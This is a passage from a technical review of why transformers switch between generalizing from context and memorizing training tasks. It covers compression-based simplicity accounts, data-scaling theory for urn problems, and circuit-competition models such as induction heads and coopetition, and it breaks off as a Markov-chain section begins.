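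### Do networks switch features when compression says they should?

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, an overlapping group (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the full tradeoff predicts what networks learn. They trained small networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. The networks could use the digit's shape or its colour as a clue, and in some experiments a pattern in the last column of pixels showed how to interpret the colour.

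The researchers scored each feature by minimum description length, with $L(p)$ bits for the model and $\ell(p)$ bits for each of the n training images:

$$\text{cost} = L(p) + n\,\ell(p)$$

A simple but unreliable feature has a low fixed penalty and a high penalty per image, so it has the lower total penalty when there are few images. To estimate the fixed penalty, the team trained networks on increasing numbers of images in which only that feature was informative, then added up the excess loss before performance levelled off. A feature that networks learn from few examples therefore counts as simple.

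In one experiment, colour agreed with the label about 75% of the time, while digit shape was fully reliable but harder to learn. Networks relied on colour when they had few images and on shape when they had many. In another, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so using shape alone gave at most 85% accuracy. Doing better required memorizing 100 pixel patterns and combining them with colour. Networks with a moderate number of images used shape, and networks with many images used the memorized patterns.

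The second experiment closely resembles the switch from G to M, with the number of patterns corresponding to D. The researchers varied the number of patterns and the reliability of the features, then compared the dataset size at which the predicted main feature changed with the size at which trained networks changed theirs. The two sizes had a correlation of 0.976, with no parameters fitted to the observed switches.

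Marty and colleagues trained a separate set of networks for each dataset size, stopping when performance on held-out data no longer improved. Their results show how the feature a network ends up using depends on the amount of data, but not whether a single network changes features as training continues. They used simple networks with two hidden layers rather than transformers, and the shift between features as data increased was gradual, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change.

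If "simple" is defined as "learned from few examples", it isn't surprising that networks trained on few examples use simple features. The result is still informative, because learning curves for isolated features correctly predicted the switch when the features competed. But the result could equally arise because the faster-learned feature wins the competition at first, without any separate preference for simplicity.

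### Simple in which language?

The compressed-file estimate of complexity avoids that circularity because computing it doesn't require training a network. But it faces the older objection that the length of a description depends on the language. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that a hypothesis can be short in one encoding and long in another, and concludes that there is no encoding-independent fact about which individual models are simple.

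The standard reply is that changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, because any general-purpose language can simulate any other. Elmoznino and colleagues call the worry "often overblown" for this reason. They argue that the fixed number will be fairly small for reasonable languages, which lack built-in commands for the particular object being described.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why the reply is weaker than it sounds. The difference between two fixed languages becomes negligible relative to the length of the data as the data grow, but for a fixed object, someone can choose languages that make the difference as large as they like.

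M has to store D tasks, so if the tasks have no pattern that a program could exploit, M's description grows with D in every language while G's stays the same length. With enough tasks, M is more complex than G whichever language one picks. With only a few tasks, the fixed difference between languages can decide the ranking, and this is where the compressed-file estimate failed. Using the formula to predict when a network switches also requires the size of the difference in complexity between M and G, which depends on the language even when the ranking doesn't.

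The size of a strategy's Python code is also a poor measure of how easily a transformer can implement it. Ridge regression takes a line or two of code because a software library solves the system of equations, while a transformer must build that calculation out of its layers. But M's exponential weighting of the stored tasks is the same operation that a transformer's attention layers use to weight their inputs. The transformer may therefore have a convenient building block for M that the size of the Python file doesn't reflect.

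Wurgaft and colleagues accept this criticism. They call the simple relation they assume between program length and a transformer's complexity "a crucial limitation", and suggest replacing it with measures of how many effective parameters a particular network uses. The learning coefficient is one such measure. It depends on the architecture, which is an advantage here because the question is what is simple for a transformer rather than simple in general.

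Researchers can measure the coefficient only in a trained network, so they can't measure it for M at high D, where a measurement would be most useful. Training a transformer to imitate M's outputs directly might make this possible, although the result could differ from the solution that ordinary training would find. Researchers could then put the measured coefficients into the formula for the odds and test whether this locates the switch better than using compressed files does.

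Even a perfect measure of simplicity would not explain why a simpler model should generalize better. Statistical learning theory proves that restricting a learner to a small enough class of models makes its training error a reliable guide to its error on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no comparable theorem covers the simplicity of an individual model. In the colour experiment, for example, the simple feature that networks used first was an unreliable shortcut.

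G generalizes because its prior matches the distribution from which the experimenter drew the tasks. Its program is short because the experimenter chose a distribution with a short formula, such as one that makes every mix of balls equally likely. If the urns came from a complicated distribution, the matching predictor would need a long program. A network biased toward simplicity might then start with a shorter rule that did worse on new urns.

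## Can the switch be predicted from the data without fitting?

Cagnetta and Christensen count the parameters a learner has to estimate for each strategy and work out how much data that takes. The theories of simplicity described so far instead measure complexity from compressed code, the weights of trained networks or separate learning curves. Cagnetta and Christensen apply their theory to the urn problem, which they describe in terms of text: an urn is a topic, a ball is a token (a word or part of a word), and a training sequence is a document. The theory needs only the numbers of urns ($D$), ball types ($m$) and draws in each document ($T$). Unlike the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, it has no constants to fit.

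The learner works from a fixed corpus of $n$ documents and can go through it many times, so the amount of data, $n$, is separate from training time, $N$, which is the number of steps the network has taken.

### How much data each strategy needs

The memorizing predictor, M, needs the $m - 1$ free proportions of every urn, or $D(m-1)$ numbers in all. Suppose someone had labelled each document with its urn. An average urn would then supply $nT/D$ draws. Estimating an urn from $t$ draws leaves an excess loss of about $(m-1)/2t$, the same price that the generalizing predictor, G, pays in a long context. Replacing $t$ with $nT/D$ gives

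$$\text{excess loss over M} \approx \frac{D(m-1)}{2nT}$$

Real documents have no labels, but Cagnetta and Christensen prove that the formula still holds when the corpus is large enough. They consider an ideal Bayesian learner that knows D, $m$ and how the experimenter draws urns, but not the urns. Its total excess loss on a new document equals the information the document adds about the urns. By a standard result in statistics, the information $n$ documents carry about $d$ parameters grows as $\frac{d}{2}\ln n$, so one more document adds about $d/2n$. Dividing by the document's $T$ draws and setting $d = D(m-1)$ gives the formula. No learner with the same corpus can do better on average over possible sets of urns.

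They put the memorizing scale at the point where the corpus has as many draws as M has parameters:

$$n_M = \frac{Dm}{T}$$

Calculating the generalizing scale requires a different learner, because the ideal Bayesian learner has the experimenter's method of drawing urns built in and so predicts exactly like G before it sees any documents. A transformer has to learn the counting rule. Cagnetta and Christensen therefore consider a learner that multiplies the counts in the context by an $m \times m$ table of weights, adds an offset for each ball type, and rescales the results to add up to 1. G is the special case in which each count affects only its own type and every offset is 1. To find this case, the learner has to estimate about $m^2$ numbers, which gives it an excess loss of about $m^2/2nT$.

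The counting rule becomes useful when it gains more than this cost. Let $I$ be the average amount by which G's loss on a new urn falls below that of a uniform guess, which gives every type probability $1/m$. Setting the cost equal to the gain gives

$$n_G = \frac{m^2}{2TI}$$

D does not appear, because the counting rule is the same for every set of urns. G comes first when $n_G$ is smaller than $n_M$, which means

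$$D > \frac{m}{2I}$$

### A case with 32 ball types

For $m = 32$ and $T = 128$, the gain from context, $I$, is about 0.23 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The counting rule should appear after about 17 documents, whatever $D$ is, and the threshold is about 70 urns.

| Urns (D) | Generalizing scale (documents) | Memorizing scale (documents) | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 | 4 | M |
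| 70 | 17 | 17 | about equal |
| 512 | 17 | 128 | G |
| 4,096 | 17 | 1,024 | G |

With 512 urns, a learner has barely begun memorizing after 128 documents. The formula gives an excess of 0.48 nats there, more than the 0.41 nats that separate a uniform guess from perfect knowledge of the urn, so the formula can't be accurate yet. At 1,280 documents it gives about 0.05 nats. M's loss on these urns is about 0.13 nats lower than G's, so by then an ideal learner would have closed roughly three-fifths of the gap between G's loss and M's. The average urn would have supplied only 2.5 documents, and about 8% of the urns would have supplied none.

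The threshold of 70 is also approximate. Cagnetta and Christensen define $n_G$ by comparing a cost with a gain, but $n_M$ by counting draws per parameter. Using the first method for both would lower the threshold to about 50. They write the condition as $D \gg m/2I$, which allows for differences of this size.

The switch also depends on document length. When documents are much shorter than $m$, most balls in a context are of types that have not appeared before, and $I$ shrinks in proportion to $T$. Halving the length then doubles the number of documents needed for memorizing but quadruples the number needed for generalizing. A corpus of short documents therefore needs more urns before G comes first.

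### Testing the scales on transformers

Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers with one attention head on corpora of many sizes. Each point on their curves averages four runs, each with new urns, documents and starting weights.

To test the memorizing scale, they rescaled the loss on the training urns so that a uniform guess scored 1 and M scored 0. Curves for twelve combinations of $m$ and D were far apart when plotted against the number of documents, but collapsed onto a single curve when plotted against $nT/Dm$, the number of draws per parameter. The tail of that curve fell in inverse proportion to the amount of data, as the formula predicts. Documents of 128, 256 and 512 draws also gave matching curves.

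The loss on new urns fell at first and then rose steeply when the corpus reached about $Dm/T$ documents. The initial fall did not depend on $D$, and the curves for different values of $m$ and $T$ lined up when the researchers divided the number of documents by $m^2/TI$. With 32 ball types and 512 urns, the losses on training urns and new urns fell together towards G's loss before separating.

This is strong evidence for how the two scales depend on $m$, D and $T$, but weaker evidence for the constants, because curves that line up on one scale would also line up on twice that scale.

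To choose which network to report, the researchers used early stopping, keeping the checkpoint from each run with the lowest loss on fresh documents from the training urns. They also searched over network width, batch size, learning rate and number of passes through the corpus, separately for every combination of $m$, D, $T$ and $n$. Larger sets of urns led to wider networks. The search did not use the loss on new urns, so the researchers did not tune the networks to show the rise.

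But the late rise depends on choosing the checkpoint that does best on the training urns. When the researchers instead chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on new urns, the rise disappeared. So even in runs with a large corpus, the network did well on new urns at some point in training.

The search also means that each curve shows what the best network of this kind can extract from a corpus, which is the right comparison for a theory about the limits set by data. A network of fixed size may extract less. Gibson and colleagues found that their transformers could memorize only some of the chains once there were more than about 256. They estimate by extrapolation that the networks would memorize none once there were more than about 5,000.

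### Documents are not training steps

The theory predicts how much data a learner needs before it can memorize, but a network may take much longer to do so. In the urn experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues with 8 ball types and 128 draws per sequence, the memorizing scale for 4,096 urns is 256 sequences. The networks saw 64 new sequences at every step, so they reached that scale after four steps. Yet at the highest task diversities they still generalized after 100,000 steps, or 6.4 million sequences. A shortage of data can't explain a delay that long, so most of it must come from the architecture, the learning rate or the way gradient descent finds the two strategies.

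Cagnetta and Christensen avoid this problem by training on each corpus until further passes bring little improvement. Their theory puts a lower limit on the amount of data at which a network could switch, and it shows, without assuming anything about compressed code, that this limit grows in proportion to D. They leave the dynamics of training as an open question, so the theory doesn't replace the fitted formula, which predicts behavior at each step.

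### What the proofs cover

The result for memorizing is a theorem about the ideal Bayesian learner as the number of documents grows, with D, $m$ and $T$ fixed. The theorem requires the distribution of documents to determine the urns, apart from their order. Cagnetta and Christensen prove that randomly drawn urns almost surely meet this condition if the documents are long enough. Three draws per document suffice for up to $m$ urns, and five for up to $m(m+1)/2$. With 32 ball types the second limit is 528 urns, so the case with 512 urns meets the condition.

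Experiments found that transformers match the ideal learner, which was not guaranteed. The classical way to learn the urns is to analyse how often pairs or longer groups of ball types occur together. The data this requires grows as $D^2$, so doubling the number of urns quadruples it. The transformers needed only twice as much data when the number of urns doubled.

The argument for the generalizing scale is weaker. Cagnetta and Christensen prove, under some technical conditions, that the excess loss is $m^2/2nT$ for a learner that fits the table of weights to documents that each come from a new urn. The corpus comes from only D urns, and the best predictions for those are not linear in the counts. The mismatch shrinks as D grows, because M's prediction for any context approaches G's. It can be severe when D is small. M's predictions are mixtures of D fixed distributions, so a learner that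 stays close to M can't reproduce the counting rule if D is less than $m$.

Cagnetta and Christensen acknowledge that there is no proof extending the result for this learner to transformers. Their transformers have between about 50,000 and 3 million parameters, and nothing restricts them to rules that are linear in the counts. Cagnetta and Christensen appeal to simplicity bias to explain why a transformer would behave as if it were fitting only $m^2$ numbers. So the theory replaces an estimated complexity with a parameter count, but it still assumes that networks find the rule with fewer parameters first. The evidence for that assumption is the early fall in loss, which came at the predicted scale for every D they tried.

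Cagnetta and Christensen also write that no learning theory of this competition existed before theirs. But in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already analysed a simplified model in which a gate chooses between an in-weights predictor and an in-context one. They identified properties of the data that make in-context learning emerge and later disappear. Cagnetta and Christensen's two scales and their tests against transformers are new.

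### Is "memorizing" the right word?

Cagnetta and Christensen call M the "specialised" predictor and find the usual label misleading, because M stores urns rather than documents. They count its success on new documents from those urns as a form of generalization within the training distribution. Their term comes from the theory of "teacher-student" networks, in which the hidden units of the network being trained gradually align with those of the network that generated its data.

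The distinction matters when the corpus is fixed, because a network could also memorize individual documents, which would raise its loss on fresh documents from the training urns. When a network switches to M, that loss falls and only the loss on new urns rises. Early stopping prevents the network from memorizing documents but not from switching to M.

### A transition without memorizing

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, had earlier derived a threshold in D for linear regression, also without fitting. Their model is a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step that transformers use to turn attention scores into weights. Apart from a small extra term, it predicts the output for a new input $x$ as

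$$\hat{y} = x^\top \Gamma \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} y_i x_i\right)$$

where $T$ is now the number of examples in the context and $\Gamma$ is a matrix that the model learns. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the average in brackets points roughly along the hidden list $w$, and $\Gamma$ only has to rescale it.

For lists of $m$ numbers, $\Gamma$ has about $m^2$ entries, so the model needs on the order of $m^2$ training contexts. This matches the number of parameters in the counting rule for urns. The urn formula also divides by $T$ because each document trains the network on $T$ predictions, while Lu and colleagues train only on the last output of each context. With almost no penalty on large weights, the error peaks when the number of contexts equals the number of weights, then falls again. Lu and colleagues expect this peak to disappear when a network sees new data at every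 step.

To find the threshold, they subtract the model's error on training tasks from its error on new ones. With long contexts and a large corpus, the difference shrinks in proportion to $1 - D/m$, reaches zero at $D = m$ and stays there. *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) explains that the model needs enough tasks to estimate the statistics of the task distribution. With fewer than $m$ tasks, the hidden lists leave out some directions. For M, the difference shrinks much more slowly, and eliminating it takes a number of tasks that grows exponentially with $m$.

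Lu and colleagues found a similar transition in two-layer softmax transformers, at slightly fewer than $m$ tasks. The thresholds that Raventós and colleagues measured also grew in proportion to $m$, but were about 2,000 times as large as $m$. These thresholds marked the number of tasks at which more training stopped pushing a network towards M, not the number needed to reveal the general rule.

Linear attention can't locate that point because it can't represent M. M's exponential weights can pick out one stored task, but linear attention summarizes every context in the same way and multiplies the result by the same matrix. More data improves the matrix but can't make the model implement M, so the late switch from G to M can't occur.

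The test loss of such a model can still rise during training, as it did with 10 tasks in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*. Each training example in that study had its own task, so 10 tasks meant only 10 examples. The rise looks like ordinary overfitting to a tiny dataset rather than a switch to M.

Turnbull and Simon reconcile the two regression results. The linear-attention rule multiplies three quantities (an output, a context input and the new input), so it is a polynomial of degree 3. When they decompose M into polynomials, the terms up to degree 3 nearly match G if the contexts are long and the tasks vary equally in all directions. Only the higher-degree terms pull predictions towards the stored tasks. A kernel machine learns low-degree terms first, so it reaches G on the way to M, whereas linear attention cannot go beyond degree 3.

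This theory also predicts, without fitting, that a kernel machine should learn the degree-3 terms after about $T^2m^2/2$ contexts, or roughly 600 for lists of 5 numbers and 7 examples per context. What happens afterwards depends on the tasks themselves as well as on how many there are. Turnbull and Simon chose four tasks of three numbers each that averaged zero and varied equally in all directions. A network with fixed random features learned to generalize almost perfectly from those four tasks and had not memorized them after a billion training samples. A threshold in D can therefore predict the switch only for tasks drawn at random.

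## Could competition between circuits explain the switch instead?

The networks that Wurgaft and colleagues trained on the most urns kept generalizing long after they had seen enough data to memorize. One possible reason is that a network carries out each strategy with a circuit, a set of connected components, and some circuits take longer to form than others. On the kinetic-competition view, the network adopts the strategy whose circuit forms faster, even if another would eventually fit the data better.

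The case for this view is strongest in classification tasks, because researchers know which components copy labels from the context and can disable, freeze or replace them.

### How a transformer copies a label

Suppose the context shows a picture of an A, the label 24, a picture of a B, the label 25, and then a new picture of an A. Each picture and each label has its own position in the sequence. At first, the position holding "24" has no information about the A before it, so the network needs two steps to find the right label.

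In the first layer, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions) copies information from the position before each label into the label's own position. The position holding "24" now also contains the information that an A came before it. When the new picture is an A, a second head in a later layer finds that position and copies the label 24 to the output. Researchers call this second head an induction head.

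The circuit therefore needs at least two attention layers, and neither step is much use without the other. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measured how long networks took to learn a matching task of this kind. Learning time grew roughly as the number of pairs in the context to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made it almost five times as long.

### A race between copying and memory

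Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, simplified the Omniglot task until one attention layer could solve it. Each of D training items is a list of 63 random numbers with a fixed label, +1 or −1. A sequence has T = 100 labelled items followed by an exact copy of one of them as the query. Each item shares a position with its label, so the network does not need the first step of the induction circuit, and a single head can find the match and read its label. A small feed-forward network after the attention layer can memorize the labels instead.

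The network memorized the labels and failed on new items when trained on far fewer than 10,000 items, but with far more it learned to copy from the context instead of memorizing. The ability to copy appeared suddenly, after a long stretch with almost no progress.

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy assumed that the attention head and the feed-forward memory work independently and add their votes:

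$$z = z_{\text{mem}}(q) + a\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{e^{s\,x_j\cdot q}}{\sum_k e^{s\,x_k\cdot q}}\;\ell_j$$

A sigmoid function turns $z$ into the probability of the label +1. The first term is the memory's contribution for the query $q$. The second is an average of the context labels $\ell_j$, with more weight on items $x_j$ that resemble the query. Two numbers describe the whole copying circuit: $s$ sets how sharply the attention focuses on the match, and $a$ sets how strongly the copied label affects the output. With 100 items, the match gets 1% of the attention when $s = 0$, about 60% when $s = 5$ and 99.6% when $s = 10$.

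Gradient descent changes $a$ and $s$ according to how much each change would lower the loss. Near the start of training, and up to a constant that sets the unit of time, the rates are

$$\frac{da}{dN} = \frac{u}{T}\left(e^{s} - c\,a\right), \qquad \frac{ds}{dN} = \frac{u}{T}\,a\,e^{s}$$

Here $u$ is the average probability that the memory gives to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and falls towards zero as the memory learns. The number $c$ also depends on the memory and stays between 0 and 1.

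These equations account for the sudden start. Progress is slow at first because the match is only one of T items, but $a$ and $s$ speed each other up. The equations also show how the circuits compete. Both rates contain $u$, so copying develops more slowly as the memory improves and leaves less loss for copying to remove. The competition is one-sided at this stage because copying hardly affects the loss until it has formed, so it hardly affects how the memory learns.

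### From the race to a threshold

If the memory finishes learning before $a$ and $s$ take off, the network never learns to copy. Nguyen and Reddy find that copying forms when

$$T\sqrt{2\pi}\;e^{-s_0} \;<\; 2\int_0^{\infty} u\;dN$$

where $s_0$ is the sharpness at the start of training. The left side is the time copying would take if the memory learned nothing. The right side is in effect the time the memory needs to learn all D items. Nguyen and Reddy measured it by training the feed-forward network alone, and found that it grows roughly as $D^{0.7}$. The task-diversity threshold D* is where the two sides are equal:

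$$D^{*} \propto T^{1/0.7}\; e^{-s_0/0.7}$$

Doubling the context length should therefore multiply the threshold by about 2.7. In the urn problem, longer documents lower the threshold because every extra draw carries information about the urn, whereas here extra items only make the match harder to find.

Nguyen and Reddy then trained the full one-layer transformer at different context lengths. The theory predicts that the threshold grows as T to the power 1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41. This is a harder test than the maps were for the Bayesian formula, because the 0.7 came from a separate network that only memorized, and nobody adjusted it to fit the transformer's thresholds. Because the theory has an unknown constant, it predicts how the threshold scales but not its value.

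Limited capacity can't explain this threshold. The feed-forward network could memorize up to about 10,000 items almost perfectly when trained alone, which is roughly where the threshold lies. Nguyen and Reddy accept that capacity may matter in other networks.

Several other predictions held up in the transformer:

- The median time to learn copying grew in proportion to T. This was also true in a transformer with two layers.
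- Some runs took much longer than the median, as expected if the time depends exponentially on $s_0$.
- Near the threshold, about 250 runs with different random seeds split into two groups. One learned to copy fairly early and the other never did, with few runs in between.
- Networks failed to learn copying much more often when every context had exactly 50 labels of each kind. With random labels, the more common label in the context is slightly more likely to be the right answer, and this small bias pushes $a$ in the right direction. Balanced contexts remove it.

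The split between runs is the hardest of these results for the Bayesian formula to explain. Near the crossover, the formula predicts that a single network will mix the two strategies. In the race, each network ends up with one strategy, and only an average over many runs looks like a mixture. The formula also has no term for a network's starting weights, whereas in the race, raising $s_0$ from 0 to 0.5 would roughly halve the threshold.

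### Why copying fades in this model

Once copying works, little loss remains and the memory learns far more slowly, by a factor of about 150 when $a = 5$. It keeps learning, though, and copying gradually becomes redundant. Nguyen and Reddy show that with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on $a$, the copying strength follows

$$a\,e^{a} = \frac{m}{\lambda}$$

where $m$ starts near 1 and shrinks as the memory grows more confident in the correct labels. Let $\lambda$ be 0.001. When $m$ is 1, $a$ is about 5.2, and copying alone gives the correct label a probability above 99%. When $m$ has fallen to 0.01, $a$ is 1.7 and the probability is 85%. At $m = 0.0001$, $a$ is 0.09 and copying does little better than guessing.

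Without the penalty, $a$ would keep growing and copying would never fade. Transience also appeared in the full transformer when the attention layer had a heavier penalty than the feed-forward memory. This is hard to reconcile with the original 2023 experiments on transience, in which a moderate penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline. Nguyen and Reddy point out that a penalty on the whole network affects both circuits, and its effects on each are hard to separate. Their equation describes one way copying can fade, but it may not be the usual way.

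Nguyen and Reddy's model also explains the switch differently from the Bayesian model. In their task, the query is an exact copy of a context item, so copying can be as accurate as memorizing. When the two have equal loss, the Bayesian formula predicts no switch to the memorizing predictor, M, if M is more complex. In their model, the network drops copying because keeping it carries a penalty and no longer brings any benefit. Wurgaft and colleagues based their classification setting on this task but added noise to the items, which gives M an advantage in fit.

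### A final strategy that still uses the context

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of networks that have to build the two-step circuit. They trained transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers on 12,800 classes of Omniglot characters, with 20 images per class. Each context held two labelled images, one of them from the query's class. As in the 2023 experiments, the network could either copy or memorize the labels.

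They used four tests to tell the possible strategies apart. In the table, the query is an image from class X. In training, class X had the label 24 and class Y had the label 25.

| Context | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| X and Y, relabelled 0 and 1 | Success requires copying from the context |
| Other classes with their own labels | Success requires labels stored in the weights, with no help from the context |
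| Other classes, one of them labelled 24 | Success requires a stored label, but the context can help to select it |
| X labelled 25 and Y labelled 24 | 25 means the network copies, 24 means it uses the stored label |

Copying appeared first and then faded. Singh and colleagues call the strategy that replaced it context-constrained in-weights learning. It is a hybrid rather than pure memorization, because the network uses a stored association to recognize the right label but has to find that label in the context first. When the right label was present next to the wrong image, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. When the right label was missing from the context, accuracy was only 0.08% even after a very long run, compared with 0.008% for guessing among 12,800 labels.

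The second-layer heads, which earlier served as induction heads, carry out the hybrid strategy. They attend from the query to the label that was paired with the query's class in training, wherever that label appears, and copy it to the output. The change is in the first layer, where the heads now attend to their own position instead of the previous one.

Singh and colleagues tested this by swapping layers between checkpoints of the same run. They gave every earlier checkpoint the second layer from the end of training. Checkpoints from after the first flat stretch behaved almost exactly as they had with their own second layer, and those that had copied before still copied. When they instead froze the first layer at some point, the network's behavior stopped changing. The switch between strategies therefore happens almost entirely in the first layer.

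### How the hybrid strategy helps copying

The shared second layer suggests that the slower strategy might help the faster one to form. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained a network on data that only copying could solve, by reassigning the labels in every context. The network got stuck on a long plateau, even though no other strategy could compete with copying. When they gave it the finished second layer from an ordinary run, it learned to copy quickly.

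That second layer came from a network that had once copied, so it might have kept something it learned then. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with second layers from a network trained on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still allowed copying to develop. Earlier ones had not learned enough to help, and later ones had probably become too specialized.

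Copying does not help the hybrid strategy develop in return. When the researchers stopped the first layer from attending to the previous position, copying never appeared, but the hybrid developed on almost the same schedule. Once fully formed, the hybrid also prevented copying from appearing. A network that had learned the hybrid first did not start copying when it was switched to the ordinary data. Copying also never appeared with smaller training sets, such as one with 1,600 classes and 5 images of each, probably because the hybrid formed too quickly.

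Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", and they built a toy model of it. Each strategy consists of three lists of numbers that all have to reach their target values. Copying needs $\mathbf{p}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, and the hybrid needs $\mathbf{h}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. The shared lists $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ stand for the second layer. The loss is

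$$\left(E_{\text{copy}} + \mu\right) E_{\text{hybrid}} + \kappa\,\|\mathbf{p}\otimes\mathbf{h}\|^2$$

$E_{\text{copy}}$ and $E_{\text{hybrid}}$ measure how far each strategy is from its target. The last term represents the competition for the first layer by penalizing having both $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{h}$. Perfect copying still leaves a loss of $\mu E_{\text{hybrid}}$, while a perfect hybrid brings the first term to zero. The hybrid takes longer to learn because its own list has 160 numbers and the others have 20.

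In most simulations, copying formed first and the hybrid later replaced it. The hybrid also got briefly worse just as copying formed. Singh and colleagues went back to their transformer's loss curves and found a similar brief worsening. This is better evidence for the toy model than the rise and fall of copying, because they had designed the model to reproduce that pattern.

### A setting in which copying lasts

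If $\mu$ is zero in the toy model, copying can reduce the loss as far as the hybrid can, so copying forms first and stays. The researchers recreated this situation in a transformer by making the matching image in the context identical to the query. Previously, it had usually been a different image of the same character. Copying no longer had to handle variation between images, and it lasted until the end of training.

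The same change worked in a 12-layer network with the design of the 2023 experiments. The evidence there is less complete because the comparison run, which used different images, had not fully lost the ability to copy when training ended. But that ability was declining, while the run with identical images showed no sign of decline.

The Bayesian formula makes the same prediction, because the loss gap closes when copying is always right. The experiment is also evidence against the simplest form of kinetic competition, in which speed alone decides which strategy wins. In Singh and colleagues' account, the faster strategy appears first, but whether it stays depends on the loss.

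### Competing directions in the weights

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, describe the competition in terms of the network's weights. They trained a transformer with two attention layers, each with one head, on pairs of tokens. Given the first token of a pair, the network must predict the second, either from an earlier occurrence of the pair in the context or from a memorized association.

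Under certain conditions, gradient descent provably keeps the main weight matrices within a space of 28 directions, each of which stands for one simple operation. The proof assumes that all memorized pairs play the same role in the data, that part of each attention head stays fixed, and that the network starts inside this space. Ordinary networks start outside it, but in the experiments their weights moved towards it during training.

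Learning concentrated on four of the directions. Three of them make up the induction circuit, one each for attending to the previous position, matching it with the query, and reading out the token that follows. The fourth maps a token directly to its memorized partner. When Musat and colleagues restricted training to these four directions, the network learned much as an unrestricted one did.

The memorized association forms first in this task, because it needs only one direction. It then reduces the gradient that the induction circuit receives to a fraction

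$$r + (1 - r)\,v$$

of its former size. Here $r$ is the share of queries with rare tokens, which the network can't memorize, and $v$ is the share of the other queries whose partner in this context differs from the usual one. With $r = 0.1$ and $v = 0.2$, the induction circuit keeps 28% of its gradient. With both at zero it gets almost none, and in-context learning stalls. The fraction has the same role as $u$ in Nguyen and Reddy's equations, since both measure how much the memory has left unsolved. But here it follows from properties of the data, without a separate measurement of how fast the memory learns.

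Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears three times in a long context, the induction circuit's gradient is about three times as large. Together, the two results help explain why varied and repetitive data favour in-context learning, but they concern why it emerges late rather than why it is later lost.

Musat and colleagues found that circuits can also cooperate. A three-layer transformer can build an induction circuit from any two of its layers, and the starting weights determine which two it uses. Two of the three possible circuits share the same first step and support each other, while the third competes with both. A large starting weight could therefore help a circuit that it wasn't part of.

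### What two predictors leave out

In classification, the M of Wurgaft and colleagues ignores the context entirely, so it would poorly describe the network that Singh and colleagues ended up with, which almost always fails if the right label is missing from the context. Wurgaft and colleagues would have had little chance of noticing such a strategy in their own networks. They used only two labels, and a context of 128 or more items nearly always contains both, so knowing which labels are present almost never rules one out.

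This gap is fairly easy to fill because the hybrid strategy is a definite rule for turning a context into a prediction. The model could include the strategy as a third predictor or use it in place of M. Wurgaft and colleagues list the restriction to two predictors as a limitation and expect adding others to be straightforward.

It is harder for a Bayesian model to explain how learning one strategy could help a network learn another. In Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses depend only on their own priors and likelihoods, so a third hypothesis can't change them. Evidence for one strategy also never makes a rival more probable. Data that only copying can solve favours copying more strongly than ordinary data does, so a Bayesian learner should adopt copying at least as readily, but the transformer had much more trouble learning it.

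Wurgaft and colleagues exclude the early part of training from their fits, and a long plateau before copying appears would fall in that part. The plateau therefore wouldn't count against their formula, but the formula also doesn't explain how the generalizing strategy first forms.

Other interventions fit a Bayesian account better. The network that had fully learned the hybrid before it saw the ordinary data never started to copy. Copying gave wrong or useless answers on all the earlier data, so a Bayesian learner would have begun the second stage with strong evidence against copying. The result can also be seen as one circuit blocking another.

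### Transience without an induction head

Supporters of the Bayesian model can reply that transience doesn't require an induction head. Nguyen and Reddy's transformer has one attention layer, too few for the two-step circuit, but it still gained and lost in-context learning. Wurgaft and colleagues' urn networks also have a single layer and show transience, and they generalize by counting balls rather than by finding a match and copying its label. No single circuit can explain transience in all these networks, so a tradeoff between loss and complexity is a more plausible common cause.

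One layer is enough in Nguyen and Reddy's task because each item shares a position with its label. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) shows that such a layer can take a vote among the labels in the context, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query, which amounts to one step of gradient descent on those examples. In the task of Singh and colleagues, images and labels have separate positions, and a one-layer network never learned to copy and went directly to the hybrid strategy. An induction circuit is therefore necessary for the generalizing phase in that task, even though other networks generalize without one.

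The reply also doesn't rule out kinetic competition. Nguyen and Reddy developed their theory for a one-layer network, where the race between copying and memory predicted how the threshold would grow with context length. Their theory doesn't cover the urn task, and nobody has yet measured how fast the counting and memorizing circuits each form on their own in that task.

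## What happens when there are four strategies?

In a Markov chain, the next state depends on the current one. A network trained on Markov chains can therefore count either how often each state occurs in the context or how often each state follows another, and with either count it can memorize or generalize. These two choices give four strategies, which makes the task a harder test for a Bayesian model that has so far been applied to only two. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced the task and described the strategies. Gibson and colleagues then traced the circuits behind them and interfered with training to find out whether a race between circuits determines which strategy a network learns.

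### Four predictors for one task

Each chain has ten states and a table of 100 probabilities, one for every possible move from a state to another or back to itself. The experimenter draws each row of the table the same way as an urn. Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 chains, with 512 states in each sequence.

Suppose the context has $t$ states and ends in state $i$. The two generalizing predictors use only counts:

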